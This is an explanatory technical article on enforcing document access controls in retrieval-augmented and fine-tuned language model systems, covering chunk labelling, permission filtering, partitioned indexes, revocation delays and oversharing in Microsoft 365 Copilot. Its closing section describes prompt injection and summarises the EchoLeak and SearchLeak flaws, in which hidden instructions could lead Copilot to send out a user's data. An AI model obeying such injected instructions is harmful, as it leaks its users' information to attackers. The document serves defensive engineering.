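# Enforcing document access controls in retrieval-augmented and fine-tuned language models

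## What a document permission is, and which copies a language model system makes

Companies, hospitals and public agencies hold documents that only some of their staff may read. Many of them now connect those documents to a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives, so that staff can ask questions in ordinary language and get written answers. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches the documents for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. In fine-tuning, engineers train the model further on the documents, so that it absorbs some of their content. *Secure multi-tenant RAG with Amazon Bedrock and Verified Permissions*, a guide from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, treats the two techniques as complementary, and a company may use both.

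Both techniques copy the documents. The permission belongs to the original file, and a copy has only the permission that somebody gives it.

### Who may read a file

An access control list records which people or groups may read a document. The *access control list* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it more broadly as a list of entities together with their access rights to a resource. In *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, a position paper from Microsoft, Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) count mailing lists and security groups as entities, as well as individual people. Groups save work because an administrator can give a new accountant access by adding one name to the finance group, without changing the permissions on thousands of files. Roles do something similar for jobs, so anyone who holds the role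 of auditor gets that role's reading rights.

The permission list on a file may not show everyone who can read it. In SharePoint, Microsoft's document store, a file can inherit permissions from the folder, library or site above it, and groups can contain other groups. To find out who may read a file, software has to trace both the inherited permissions and the group memberships.

A tenant is one customer of a service that many customers share. Two competing law firms that rent the same document assistant are separate tenants, and neither should see the other's files. Tenants also have internal boundaries. In the ordinary case described in the AWS guide, staff in one department should see only that department's material, while executives need to read material from several departments.

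Software has to know who is asking before it can apply permissions. Microsoft defines authentication as "the process of proving that you are who you say you are", and authorization as granting an authenticated party permission to do something. Passwords and identity cards are used for authentication, and access control lists for authorization. NIST calls authentication a frequent "prerequisite" to allowing access, but a system can authenticate a user correctly and still skip authorization. In an example from AWS's *Authorizing access to data with RAG implementations*, an employee called Bob, who belongs to the sales team and to Project A, signs in correctly and asks for the status of his project. The search returns the status of both Project A and Project C, which Bob is not allowed to read, because the system has not yet compared the results with his rights.

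Suppose a company's chief executive, finance director and head of human resources share a restructuring memo that proposes closing the Leeds office in March and cutting forty jobs there. The memo's access control list names only those three people. Dana, a sales manager in Leeds, has an account on the company's document assistant, like everyone else at the company.

### From file to answer

*SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026) surveys 72 papers on privacy in RAG and divides RAG into indexing, retrieval and generation. Indexing happens ahead of time, while retrieval and generation happen each time somebody asks a question.

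A program called an indexer first reads the files. It signs in as an application, under its own identity, and usually needs broad access rights. The company's indexer can therefore open the memo, although only three people can. It cuts the text into chunks, passages that the system will store and retrieve as units. Some systems cut at paragraphs and others at a fixed length. The system in *DCD* (2026) slides a window along the document so that neighbouring chunks share 5 to 10% of their length, to avoid cutting ideas off at a boundary. With this overlap, some sentences of the memo are stored twice.

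An embedding model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (Nouyep, Puys and Salva, 2026) defines this as eᵢ = Φ(cᵢ), where the encoder Φ maps chunk cᵢ to a vector eᵢ of d numbers, scaled to length 1. The indexer puts the vectors in a vector store, a database built to find the vectors nearest a given one. The system normally stores each chunk's text beside its vector or one lookup away, because it will need the words later.

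When Dana types "What is planned for the Leeds office next year?", the same embedding model turns her question into a vector e_q. The store scores every chunk by the inner product of the two vectors:

score(i) = e_q · eᵢ

For vectors of length 1, this is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and falls as they diverge. The system keeps the k highest-scoring chunks, often using a shortcut that finds nearly the best ones without scoring them all. The memo's paragraph on Leeds will score very high because it is about exactly what Dana asked. The formula includes no information about Dana. Nouyep and colleagues point out that similarity search determines which documents are relevant, but not whether the user may see them. A system can filter by permission before or after the search, but someone has to build that filter.

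In the last step, the system puts the chosen chunks into the prompt, the text that the language model receives, along with the question and some fixed instructions. The model writes its answer from this prompt. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) points out that the language model plays no part in retrieval. The model therefore cannot stop the system from fetching the memo, and it is not a good place to check permissions afterwards either. AWS tells developers that language models are not built to make authorization decisions, and advises them to assume that anything in a prompt could appear in the answer to the person asking.

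Ordinary search engines have the same kind of index and mostly escape the problem. AWS explains why: a search engine gives the user a link, and the user then opens the source, where the file server checks permission. RAG answers straight from the copy. Dana never asks the file server for the memo, so the file server never gets the chance to refuse her. (An old-fashioned search page that prints a snippet under each link already leaks a line or two in this way.)

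### Fine-tuning

A language model's knowledge is in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller set of texts, such as a company's contracts or code, so that the model picks up their vocabulary, facts and house style. Engineers can change all the weights or train an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model. Each text shifts many weights that other texts also shift, so no one can look up an individual text in the model afterward. RAG keeps its knowledge in an index outside the model, and a company can update that knowledge by refreshing the index, without full retraining. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2026) lists this as an advantage of the method. The difference also matters for permissions, because an administrator can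 delete the memo's chunks from an index, but a set of weights has no corresponding entry to delete.

### Where the memo now exists

After a few weeks of use, a system with all the common features holds the memo's content in at least five forms besides the file.

| Copy | What it holds of the memo | Does the permission come with it by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Chunks | The memo's own words, in pieces | No. The indexer must write the list onto every piece |
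| Embeddings | A list of numbers for each piece | No. The vector itself has no place for a list, so the store must keep one beside it |
| Cached answers | Sentences the model wrote for someone who could read the memo | No. A simple cache files them by question |
| Summaries | A shorter text the model wrote from the memo | No. The software that stores the summary must give it a list |
| Weights | Traces spread over many numbers | No, and no single number belongs to the memo alone |

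Vendors have worked most on the first two rows. In Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026), engineers who built such a system for a customer warn that file storage, search indexes and retrieval layers "do not natively understand" SharePoint's lists. Their indexer had to read each document's permissions, resolve the inheritance and write the permitted users and groups into fields of the index. For chunked documents, Microsoft's documentation for Azure AI Search, its cloud search service, tells developers who use sensitivity labels (marks such as "confidential" that carry access rules) to copy the label onto each chunk, and warns that the service otherwise does not filter references to chunks. A company could therefore label the memo correctly and still have a dozen unlabelled pieces of it in the index.

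When a permission does reach the index, it is a copy that can go out of date. Suppose the finance director leaves the project and the chief executive takes her off the access list. Microsoft's engineers acknowledge that someone in her position may still see the content through the index until the indexer next runs, and their customer accepted a bounded delay. According to Microsoft's documentation, from the 2026 preview version on, a successful indexer run picks up changes to items that have their own permissions, but changes inherited from a folder or site need an explicit refresh. A system can avoid outdated copies by querying the source directly instead of keeping an index. Microsoft offers both designs for SharePoint. The remote one honours document permissions without extra configuration, and the indexed one does so "when configured".

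Cached answers and summaries differ from the other copies because the model writes new text. A cache saves money by storing an answer and reusing it when the same or a similar question arrives. If the head of human resources asks about Leeds on Monday and Dana asks on Tuesday, a cache that checks only the question will give Dana the answer written for a permitted reader. No search takes place on Tuesday, so a search filter cannot prevent this. Summaries can be a routine part of indexing. The system in *RH-RAG* (2026) divides each document into segments of 20,000 to 30,000 tokens (word fragments, the units in which models process text). A model writes a short summary of each segment, which the system stores alongside the ordinary chunks and uses to decide which regions of the collection to search. One sentence in such a summary could reveal the memo's whole point. In *Data Governance for Generative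 and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026) list seven states that information passes through in these systems, from collected and retrieved to generated, remembered and acted upon, and argue that classical data governance covers only the first.

Weights are the hardest case because anyone who can query the model can query everything it was trained on. Short of special designs, the only permission available is permission to use the model. Bhatt and colleagues write that fine-tuning on several departments' data without access control "flattens internal data silos". They add that this matters even if the model never repeats a document word for word, since a paraphrase reveals the content just as well. A model trained on the memo might never quote it but still suggest that Dana leave Leeds out when she drafts next year's sales plan.

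### What the permission ought to guarantee

Bodea and colleagues found that many of the papers they surveyed discuss leakage, but few specify which form they protect against. Each kind of copy should be checked against the same requirement, that a person should learn nothing from the system that depends on a document they are not permitted to read.

The idea is older than language models. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, credits it to the computer scientists Goguen and Meseguer, who called it noninterference. One party does not interfere with another if nothing the first does can influence the outputs that the second later sees. Rushby makes this exact by comparing two histories of a machine. Let α be the full sequence of actions by everyone, and let a be an action by the observer, whom he writes as dom(a). Delete from α every action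 by parties who must not influence that observer, and call the result purge(α, dom(a)). The machine is secure if

test(α, a) = test(purge(α, dom(a)), a)

for every α and a, where test gives the output that the observer gets back. For Dana, imagine a second assistant, identical to the first except that nobody ever gave it the memo. It has no chunks or embeddings of it, no summaries, no cached answers that drew on it and no weights that trained on it. Dana may ask either assistant anything she likes, as often as she likes. If she can tell which one she is talking to, the real one fails. Language models pick their words partly at random, so the comparison is between the probabilities of each answer and not between two particular replies.

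This requires more than preventing Dana from opening the file. Even if she cannot open it, the system fails if the assistant tells her that Leeds closes in March, without naming a source. It also fails if the assistant replies that it may not discuss the Leeds restructuring, which confirms that there is one, or if it gives her four passages where she always gets five, because a filter removed the memo without replacing it. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, similarly describe confidentiality as a policy that an attacker cannot infer secret input from a system's output, and note that access control does not directly enforce it. Rushby criticizes definitions written in terms of access control because one can build systems that obey the letter of such a rule and are obviously insecure.

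Under the strict requirement, the assistant may still tell Dana about the closure if the chief executive announces it to all staff, because she may read the announcement and the second assistant would have it too. The announcement itself depends on the memo, though, and plain noninterference handles that poorly. Much of Rushby's report concerns policies that let information pass from one party to another only through a trusted intermediary, such as an official who declassifies papers. Here the chief executive is the intermediary, and a model that writes a summary counts as one only if somebody has decided to trust it with that job.

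"A person" also has to include whoever receives the output. For example, the chief executive, who is allowed to read the memo, might ask the assistant to draft an email to Dana, who is not. Checking only the executive's permissions would let the memo reach the model, so Bhatt and colleagues would check the permissions of everyone involved in the interaction before giving the model any document.

Products usually offer something weaker, commonly trimmed search results. Azure AI Search, for example, returns only documents whose synchronised permission data grants the caller access. This protects chunks, within the limits of the synchronisation, but not cached answers or model weights. Researchers use a similar property called policy isolation, which means that a query made under one permission policy returns no document governed by another. Nouyep and colleagues measure it by the share of queries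 that return at least one forbidden document and the share of returned chunks that are forbidden, both of which should be zero. They treat it as separate from keeping stored embeddings unreadable and from hiding which policy a stored item belongs to. A system could have perfect isolation and still let someone with access to the vector store reconstruct the memo's text.

Another common rule is that the assistant has only the requester's permissions. Under the design principles of *Privacy Conductor* (2026), the assistant inherits those permissions exactly, holds no credentials of its own, and refuses any request it cannot confirm is permitted. The wording of a request does not affect the decision, so Dana cannot gain access by rephrasing hers. However, if the assistant refuses her question about Leeds but says it found nothing about Bristol, she might infer that it holds documents about Leeds.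 Microsoft has also described the goal as every response obeying the file-level permissions at the source. This resembles the strict requirement but does not define what it means for a sentence, rather than a file, to obey those permissions.

A practical reason to settle for the weaker versions is that they are easier to audit. An auditor can compare a list of search results with the access control lists line by line. To test the strict requirement directly, the auditor would need the second assistant, which never held the memo, and would have to ask both assistants every question Dana might think of.

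## Checking permissions during retrieval

The similarity score doesn't depend on who is asking, so to keep the restructuring memo out of Dana's answers, engineers have to add a step that checks her rights against each chunk's access control list. They can put that step in four places.

Developers can build a separate index for each role, containing only the chunks that role may read, and send each question to the index for that user's role. They can pre-filter, which means finding the chunks the user may read and searching only those. They can filter during the search, checking each chunk's permission as the algorithm reaches it. Or they can post-filter, which means searching everything and then removing the results the user may not read.

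### Before the prompt or after the answer

"Post-filtering" refers to two designs, one much safer than the other. In the safer design, the software removes forbidden chunks from the search results before building the prompt, so the language model never receives them. In the riskier design, the model writes its answer using all the results, and the software then inspects the answer and removes parts of it. By then, any sentence may depend on a forbidden document. For example, a checker would have to detect that "the Leeds team should hold off on renewing its phone contract" comes from a forbidden memo, although the sentence shares almost no words with it.

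Popular advice often rejects filtering after retrieval. In their account of the SharePoint project, Microsoft's engineers list it among the pitfalls because the data has already leaked to the application by then, and they conclude that authorization should always come before retrieval. The team behind OpenFGA, an open-source system for managing permissions, calls post-filtering the most common approach and puts the check between retrieval and the model. The two disagree less than it seems. The Microsoft engineers worry about the application, which briefly holds the forbidden document and could write it to a log or skip the check because of a bug. That is a good reason to have the search service drop forbidden results before it replies. But a model that never received the document cannot repeat it, whichever component did the filtering.

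### Running out of results

A more practical problem with post-filtering is that it can remove most or all of the search results. Suppose a user may read 1% of a collection of a million chunks, and the search returns the ten nearest chunks. If permission is unrelated to relevance, the expected number of readable results is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, and about nine searches in ten leave the user with nothing. For an average of ten readable results, the search must return 10 ÷ 0.01 = 1,000. Even then, about 46% of searches yield fewer than ten, and reaching ten in 95% of searches takes nearly 1,600 results.

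In general, a search for k readable chunks has to go through about k ÷ s candidates, where s is the share of the collection that the user may read. *HoneyBee* (Zhong, Lentz and colleagues, 2025) reports the same relationship in a real vector database. Recall, the share of the truly nearest readable chunks that a search finds, rose in proportion to the number of candidates until that number approached k ÷ s, and then levelled off. The paper also gives 1,000 candidates as a typical upper limit in databases such as pgvector, the vector extension of PostgreSQL. A user with 1% access who needs 10 chunks is already at that limit. The OpenFGA team advises developers to fetch two or three times as many candidates as they need, which suits someone who may read a third of the collection or more. For the user with 1% access, the resulting 30 candidates would include 0.3 readable chunks on average.

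All this assumes that what people may read is independent of what they ask about, but people tend to ask about their own work. If a sales manager can read half the chunks near her question about sales, 20 candidates are enough. Dana can read few of the chunks nearest her question about Leeds, because they come from the memo and the personnel papers around it. If she may read only one in a thousand of the chunks near the question, the search needs 10,000 candidates. So the s in the formula should be the share of chunks near the question that the user may read, which an administrator cannot look up in advance.

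Zhong and colleagues left this correlation out of their model for simplicity. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, tested the correlation's effect on a million image vectors with artificial permissions. They varied the share of queries drawn from data the asker could read, from all to none. With one shared index and a filter, recall for the top ten fell to between 0.90 and 0.93 when the queries lay outside the readable data. Recall stayed at 0.99 or above with indexes that contained only permitted vectors.

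A shortfall is also a leak, since Dana can notice a missing passage unless the system searches further to replace it.

### Filtering inside the search

Hierarchical navigable small world (HNSW) is a common kind of vector index. It links each vector to a few of its near neighbours, forming a graph, with sparser layers on top for long jumps. A search starts at the top layer and follows links toward the question's vector. On the bottom layer, it keeps a list of the best candidates while it explores their neighbours. A longer list makes the search more thorough but slower.

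With in-search filtering, the algorithm tests permission as it walks the index and continues until it has enough permitted chunks. Azure AI Search does this by default. According to Microsoft's *Add a filter to a vector query in Azure AI Search*, its preFilter mode applies the filter during the walk on each shard, which is one piece of a large index. *Filtering vector search results*, a manual page for the open-source search engine OpenSearch, has an example of pre-filtering in the strict sense, where the engine filters first and then computes exact scores for the remaining chunks. A developer therefore cannot tell from the term "pre-filter" in a product's documentation which method the product uses.

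Azure also offers postFilter, which filters each shard's results before merging them, and a preview mode called strictPostFilter, which finds the overall top results first and may return none after filtering. Indexes created before about October 15, 2023 still default to postFilter, and a company has to recreate them to change the default. Microsoft says preFilter returns k results whenever k permitted ones exist, but HNSW search is approximate, so it may miss some of the k nearest.

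The extra walking takes time. Microsoft compared preFilter with postFilter on indexes of three sizes:

| Vectors in the index | Filter lets through much of the collection | Filter lets through little |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About the same speed (over 30% passes) | About 50% slower (under 0.1% passes) |
| 1 million | About 30% slower (over 30% passes) | About 7 times slower (under 2% passes) |
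| 1 billion | About 50% slower (over 5% passes) | About 7 times slower (under 10% passes) |

The two ranges in the last row overlap, so those figures are rough. Microsoft's summary that the mode is "orders of magnitude slower" on larger datasets overstates the slowdown it measured. The tests used one simple filter, and a permission filter that matches lists of groups may take longer.

Han and colleagues give a formula from which one can estimate the cost for the 1% user. They define an inflation factor, the size of the index divided by the number of vectors in it that the user may read. For the 1% user it is 100, so a candidate list of 100 has to grow to 10,000. On their machine, with vectors of 128 numbers, search time followed

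T = 0.0821 log₂ n + 0.1159 ef + 2.311

where n is the number of vectors in the index and ef the length of the candidate list. This gives about 1,163 for the shared index of a million chunks and about 15 for a separate index of the 10,000 chunks that the user may read, a ratio of nearly 80.

Comparing the question with each of the 10,000 readable chunks takes 10,000 comparisons, whereas exploring 10,000 candidates with 16 links each could take up to 160,000. Strict pre-filtering is therefore better for people with very narrow access, provided that the system can quickly list the chunks they can read. Microsoft also suggests an exhaustive search when few documents match.

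The search can also visit only permitted vectors, but removing the others may split the graph into disconnected pieces. The ACORN index adds extra links to compensate. In tests on image vectors by Han and colleagues, its lighter version had recall below 0.40, while the version with more links reached 0.94 to 0.97.

### An index for each role

If every role has its own index, a search never touches a forbidden vector and needs no filter. Many services similarly give each customer a separate namespace. Separate indexes take more storage, because a chunk that twenty roles may read is stored twenty times. People with several roles need either several searches or an index for their combination of roles.

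HoneyBee is a compromise between one shared index and one index per role. An administrator sets a storage limit and a minimum recall, and the software looks for the arrangement of overlapping partitions with the shortest average search time. Finding the best arrangement is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case in reasonable time, so HoneyBee builds one step by step. It starts with all chunks in one partition, then repeatedly splits the largest partition that serves more than one role until it reaches the storage limit. In each split, it moves roles one at a time into a new partition, choosing the role that reduces search time the most per unit of added storage. If roles in both partitions need a chunk, HoneyBee stores it in both.

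Each role's documents stay in one partition. Search time grows with the logarithm of a partition's size, so searching a role's documents in two partitions usually takes longer than searching them in one. A routing table records which partitions each user needs, and the database still filters any partition that contains chunks the user may not read.

Zhong and colleagues tested this on a million rows of Wikipedia text with 1,000 invented users and 100 invented roles, at a recall of 0.95. They compared it with row-level security, a PostgreSQL feature that here filters the results of a search over one shared index. Storage figures are relative to that index.

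| Artificial permission structure | Average share a user may read | Storage, one index per role | Storage, one index per combination of roles | HoneyBee against the shared index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, like an organisation chart | 3.6% | 3.5× | 3.5× | 6 times faster at 1.4× storage |
| Random | 5.4% | 3.8× | 74.9× | 1.3 times faster at 1.9× storage |
| Job roles, up to three per user | 12.8% | 7.0× | 134× | Over twice as fast at about 3× storage |
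| Job roles, up to nine per user | 28.5% | 7.0× | 408× | Little to gain, since even one index per role was hardly faster |

The sixfold gain in the paper's abstract comes from the most favourable row of its results. With random permissions there are no clean groups of documents to split off, and with nine roles per user most people can read so much that filtering a shared index already works well. Real companies' permissions probably lie somewhere between the tree and the random case, but the experiment did not test any real company's permissions.

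Han and colleagues divide the collection more finely, by the exact set of roles that may read each chunk. The memo's chunks would form one block, readable by the chief executive, the finance director and the head of human resources, and all-staff announcements would form another. They then copy and merge blocks within a storage budget. A block can be copied into another whose readers may all read it, so the announcements can go into the memo's block. Merging two blocks uses no extra storage, but the merged block can contain chunks that some of its users may not read. Blocks of fewer than about 3,000 vectors get no graph, because scanning them is faster.

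At query time, the system first searches the groups in which the user may read everything. It then searches mixed groups, where the user may read only some of the contents, using the distance of the tenth-best result so far as a limit. If a first pass over a mixed group shows that it cannot contain anything nearer, the system stops searching that group. This cut short at least 68% of visits to mixed groups.

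The tests used a million image vectors, about two million vectors from the PAPER dataset and 212,404 vectors of Amazon book reviews. The researchers generated permissions for 64 to 87 roles from a benchmark of organisational access rules. With a budget of 10% extra storage, their index was on average 13, 43 and 9 times faster than HoneyBee on the three datasets, and 2.2 to 5.6 times faster than SIEVE, which builds indexes for the filters that past queries used most. An index for each role would have needed 5 to 15 times the storage. The comparison is somewhat unfair to HoneyBee, since a 10% budget leaves it little room and the HoneyBee paper reported its best result at 40%. A variant of the new index searched nearly as fast and arranged the million image vectors in two to four seconds, compared with 77 seconds to 22 minutes for the main method.

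Partitioning is worthwhile for people with narrow access. Han and colleagues keep one additional shared index and send a query there if the user may read more than 80% of the collection. With that rule, their system stayed close to the ideal of a separate index for every combination of roles. They chose the 80% threshold, though, and the last row of the HoneyBee results suggests that partitioning may lose its advantage at a much lower level of access, at least for people with many roles. A company might reasonably give its sales staff partitions and its auditors a filtered shared index.

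If a partition contains only chunks the user is permitted to read, the database can skip the permission filter, but an error in the routing table would then expose the whole partition.

### Where the permission data comes from

Each of these checks needs up-to-date information about who may read what. Azure AI Search mostly uses the labels that an indexer copied onto every chunk. According to Microsoft's *Query-time ACL and RBAC enforcement in Azure AI Search*, the application sends the user's sign-in token with the query. The service reads the user's identity from the token, fetches the user's groups from Microsoft's directory, builds a filter from both and adds it to the search. A chunk passes if any identifier matches. If the lookup fails, the service returns an error and no results, so the failure doesn't expose restricted documents.

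According to the same documentation, two preview versions from 2025 had a less safe default. An application that used the service's own key and did not send a user token got every document back. Since November 2025, a query without a token no longer returns protected documents. Applications built on the earlier versions could have had correct labels on every chunk without any permission check being applied.

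Copied labels can also be incomplete. Microsoft's SharePoint indexer does not support guest users or links that open a file to anyone or to the whole organisation, so some people who are allowed to read a file will not find it. It also ignores SharePoint's information management policies, which can restrict access, so it could expose a restricted document. The service reads at most 1,000 permission entries for a SharePoint file and 32 for a file in Azure's data lake storage, and it may not enforce entries beyond the limit.

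The remote SharePoint source checks permissions live and has none of these gaps. Microsoft recommends it for anyone who needs the full SharePoint permission model. With this source, the assistant depends on SharePoint's own search for speed, availability and quality of results.

Relationship-based authorization keeps permissions in a separate service, as Google does with Zanzibar. OpenFGA, which follows the same approach, stores individual facts rather than a complete list of readers for each document. For example, it might store that Beth is a viewer of the engineering folder and that the roadmap is in that folder. A rule lets anyone who can view a folder view the documents in it. To decide whether Beth may read the roadmap, the service follows the chain from her to the folder to the document.

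In OpenFGA's example, Anne owns the folder, Beth may view it and Carl may view only the roadmap. When Carl's search returns three documents, the application checks all three with OpenFGA in one request and keeps only the roadmap for the prompt. This is called post-filtering. The application can instead pre-filter by first asking OpenFGA for every document Carl may view and passing that list to the vector store. The OpenFGA team recommends pre-filtering for users with access to relatively few documents. An executive's list could have hundreds of thousands of entries.

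Storing permissions as relationships makes them easy to change. Taking Beth off the folder means deleting one statement, and the next check on any document in the folder reflects the change. This holds if the company manages its permissions directly in OpenFGA. If the documents are in SharePoint or Google Drive, someone has to copy the permissions into OpenFGA and keep them in sync, and the copies can go out of date like any other label.

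### Following a revocation

Suppose the chief executive takes the finance director off the memo's access list at 9:00, and the indexer runs at half past every hour. The finance director can no longer open the file in SharePoint, but her identifier is still on every chunk of the memo in the index. If she asks the assistant about Leeds at 9:10, the filter lets the memo through. At 9:30 the indexer starts, finds the change in SharePoint's change log and rewrites the labels on the chunks. After that, the filter blocks the memo when she asks.

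The longest delay is therefore one interval plus the time the run takes, if the run succeeds. Microsoft allows intervals from five minutes to one day. For faster updates, a company has to use what Microsoft calls a push model, in which its own software sends changes to the index as they happen. The engineers on the SharePoint project also suggest having SharePoint trigger the indexer whenever a permission changes.

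Changes to inherited permissions need an explicit refresh. If the chief executive removes the finance director from the project folder that holds the memo, the memo keeps its old labels until an administrator requests a refresh and the indexer runs again, or until somebody edits the memo, which makes the indexer recalculate its permissions. The delay therefore has no upper limit. In interface versions from before May 2026, the indexer recorded permissions only when it first read a file, and every later change needed a manual request.

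She may also lose access by leaving a group. The labels on the memo's chunks name the group and can stay as they are, but the search service needs her updated membership. Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about when the service gets it. According to the page on query-time enforcement, the service fetches group membership from the directory for the query, but the overview of document-level access lists group changes among those that appear only after the index synchronises. A company that relies on groups should test this by removing a test account from a group and timing how long the account can still retrieve the group's documents. Amazon's managed equivalent uses group membership data it collected earlier, according to AWS's *Document-level access controls*, so a departed member keeps her access until it collects the data again.

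When data is partitioned, revoking access can require changing which documents a partition stores. In HoneyBee, removing a person from a role changes only the routing table, but withdrawing a document from a role means deleting it from a partition and updating that partition's index. Han and colleagues warn that deleting many vectors from one large graph can break its connections and force a complete rebuild. They leave handling continuous revocations to future work.

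### What a correct check guarantees

If the labels are current and every query passes through the filter with the right identity, the only chunks that enter Dana's prompt are ones she is allowed to read. This property, called policy isolation, does not depend on the language model. Even if Dana tricks the model into ignoring its instructions, the memo's chunks will not be in the prompt.

The filter enforces the access list even when oversharing has made the list too permissive. It also checks only whether the user may read a document, not whether the document is safe for the model to read. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 64 papers on attacks, and in 42 of them the attack begins with someone planting material in the collection. If Dana has permission to open a planted file, the filter will let the model read it.

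Filtering during retrieval cannot enforce some policies. Xu and colleagues define protected knowledge as content that a system may use to support an answer but may not reveal beyond set limits. For instance, a hospital might let its assistant use patient records to report an average waiting time but forbid it to mention any patient. An access control list can only admit a record to the prompt or keep it out. Once a record is in the prompt, the system relies on the model to keep its details out of the answer, which has all the weaknesses of a check made after the answer is generated.

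Search time can also depend on chunks the user isn't allowed to read, because the algorithm has to search through them in a shared index. A separate index without those chunks avoids this.

Finally, the filter covers only requests that go through the search, so it does not apply to cached answers. It also does not stop someone with direct access to the vector store, which is why some researchers try to build access control into the embeddings themselves.

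## Leaks that pass the permission check

Confidential material can leak even when the permission filter works correctly. The best-documented cases come from Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. Copilot is a RAG system that draws on files, emails, chats and meetings, and Microsoft states that it retrieves only content the current user is authorised to access. Microsoft repeated this claim in updated guidance in August 2026, according to Collab365's *Microsoft details what Copilot can access and retain*. None of the cases below contradicts it.

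### Files that too many people may read

Oversharing means that a document's permissions are broader than its owner intended. According to Microsoft's 2024 guidance for SharePoint administrators, this happens because people upload files without checking who can read the folder, and because some prefer to share with a large group instead of choosing individuals. SharePoint makes broad sharing easy with a built-in group called "Everyone except external users" and links that work for anyone in the organisation.

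Suppose the head of human resources saves a second copy of the restructuring memo in a planning folder so the finance director can comment on it, and doesn't notice that all staff can read the folder. The copy inherits the folder's permissions. SharePoint now lets Dana read the memo, but she doesn't know it exists. A week later she asks Copilot to help her write goals for the Leeds sales team. The memo is about Leeds and next year, so it scores high in the search. The filter finds Dana among the permitted readers and lets the memo through.

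A comedy sketch with almost this plot circulated on TikTok in December 2026. John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, asked security specialists whether it happens in real companies. Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the security company Zenity, reported many cases in which AI agents "revealed material information to employees who should not have had that access". He named no company and gave no count, and Zenity sells software that monitors such agents, so his remark is weak evidence of how common the problem is. Its existence is not in dispute, and Microsoft itself calls oversharing one of the most common risks for organisations deploying Copilot.

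Bargury thinks the people who designed permission systems assumed that the effort of searching would put off curious employees. An employee with enough time could always have found salary lists and disciplinary files in badly protected folders, but few people bothered to look. Companies therefore relied on that effort as well as on permissions, usually without knowing it. An assistant that searches everything in a second removes that protection.

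Ordinary company search had already removed some of that protection, but Dana would still have had to think of typing "closure" or "redundancies". With Copilot, she needn't suspect anything and only has to ask about her own goals.

This leak does not violate even the strict requirement that Dana learn nothing from documents she may not read, because the access list on the copy permits her to read it. Any automatic check would miss the leak, since the head of human resources never recorded what she intended anywhere software could find it.

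Worry about oversharing has slowed Copilot's adoption, though by how much is unclear. Palmer (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns*, reports a July 2026 survey of security leaders by CoreView, which sells tools for managing Microsoft 365 and so profits from this worry. Two-thirds of the organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot, and 73% of the respondents in those organisations said the reason was fear that AI would reveal confidential internal information. That is about half of everyone surveyed, which is lower than the article's opening line suggests. Palmer gives no sample size, and the survey measured fear of leaks rather than how often they happen.

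### Rules on top of the access list

A company may want to limit what readers and their software do with a file's contents, as well as who can open it. Microsoft's sensitivity labels can set such limits. When a label encrypts a file, each reader holds specific rights to it, including VIEW (reading) and EXTRACT (copying content out). According to Microsoft, Copilot returns the file's contents only to users who hold both rights. The chief executive could therefore let the finance director read the memo but keep it out of Copilot's answers to her by granting her VIEW without EXTRACT.

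Companies can also set data loss prevention policies, which block software from handling labelled content in certain ways, even for people who have permission to read it.

Microsoft says that Copilot doesn't recognise the labels that protect Teams meetings and chats, so an answer that uses text from a meeting chat can't inherit the chat's label. Labels can also block people who should have access. Microsoft says that if an author encrypts a file and chooses its readers by hand, Copilot usually can't use the file in SharePoint for a reader who hasn't opened it or referred to it directly.

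In February 2026 a rule of this kind failed in use. John, citing *The Register*, reports that Microsoft acknowledged a code error that had let Copilot Chat summarise emails labelled confidential from users' own Sent Items and Drafts folders. Data loss prevention policies should have blocked this. Microsoft said it had addressed the issue.

The error did not, by itself, show any email to a new reader, because the emails were in the user's own outgoing mail, which she had the right to open. But a company that sets such a policy is worried about where the content goes next. A lawyer can paste a summary of a privileged email into a shared document, and the summary may not have the email's label. Collab365 notes that Copilot also keeps a history of prompts and responses that administrators can search, so another copy of the summary is stored there.

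This is the clearest bug among the cases here, because the company had written the right rule and the software did not apply it. Administrators can look for such bugs before staff run into them by labelling a harmless email, placing it in each mailbox folder and asking the assistant to summarise it. Testing only the inbox would have missed the February error.

### Instructions from outside

In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in text that a model reads, and the model follows them. This works because language models cannot reliably distinguish instructions from other text in their prompts. An assistant that reads incoming email processes text written by strangers with its user's permissions. Security companies have published four sets of flaws in Microsoft's assistants that could have let an attacker make the assistant send out information its user could read.

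Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak on June 11, 2025. Fortune (2025) described it as the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent, meaning that the victim did not have to click on anything or interact with a message. It exposed sensitive information from the applications and data sources connected to the victim's Copilot. Aim had reported the flaw in January, and it was fixed by the time of publication, according to Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about such attacks. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw and customers did not have to do anything.

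SearchLeak, a Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw that the security company Varonis published on June 15, 2026, needed one click from the victim. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency response team, ThaiCERT, says the flaw exposed emails, SharePoint and OneDrive files, and one-time sign-in codes. Both that notice and Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* describe the theft as possible. Microsoft had fixed the flaw before Varonis published it. Varonis called it critical, but Microsoft scored it 6.5 out of 10 because the victim had to act. The US National Vulnerability Database judged that the victim didn't have to act and scored it 7.5.

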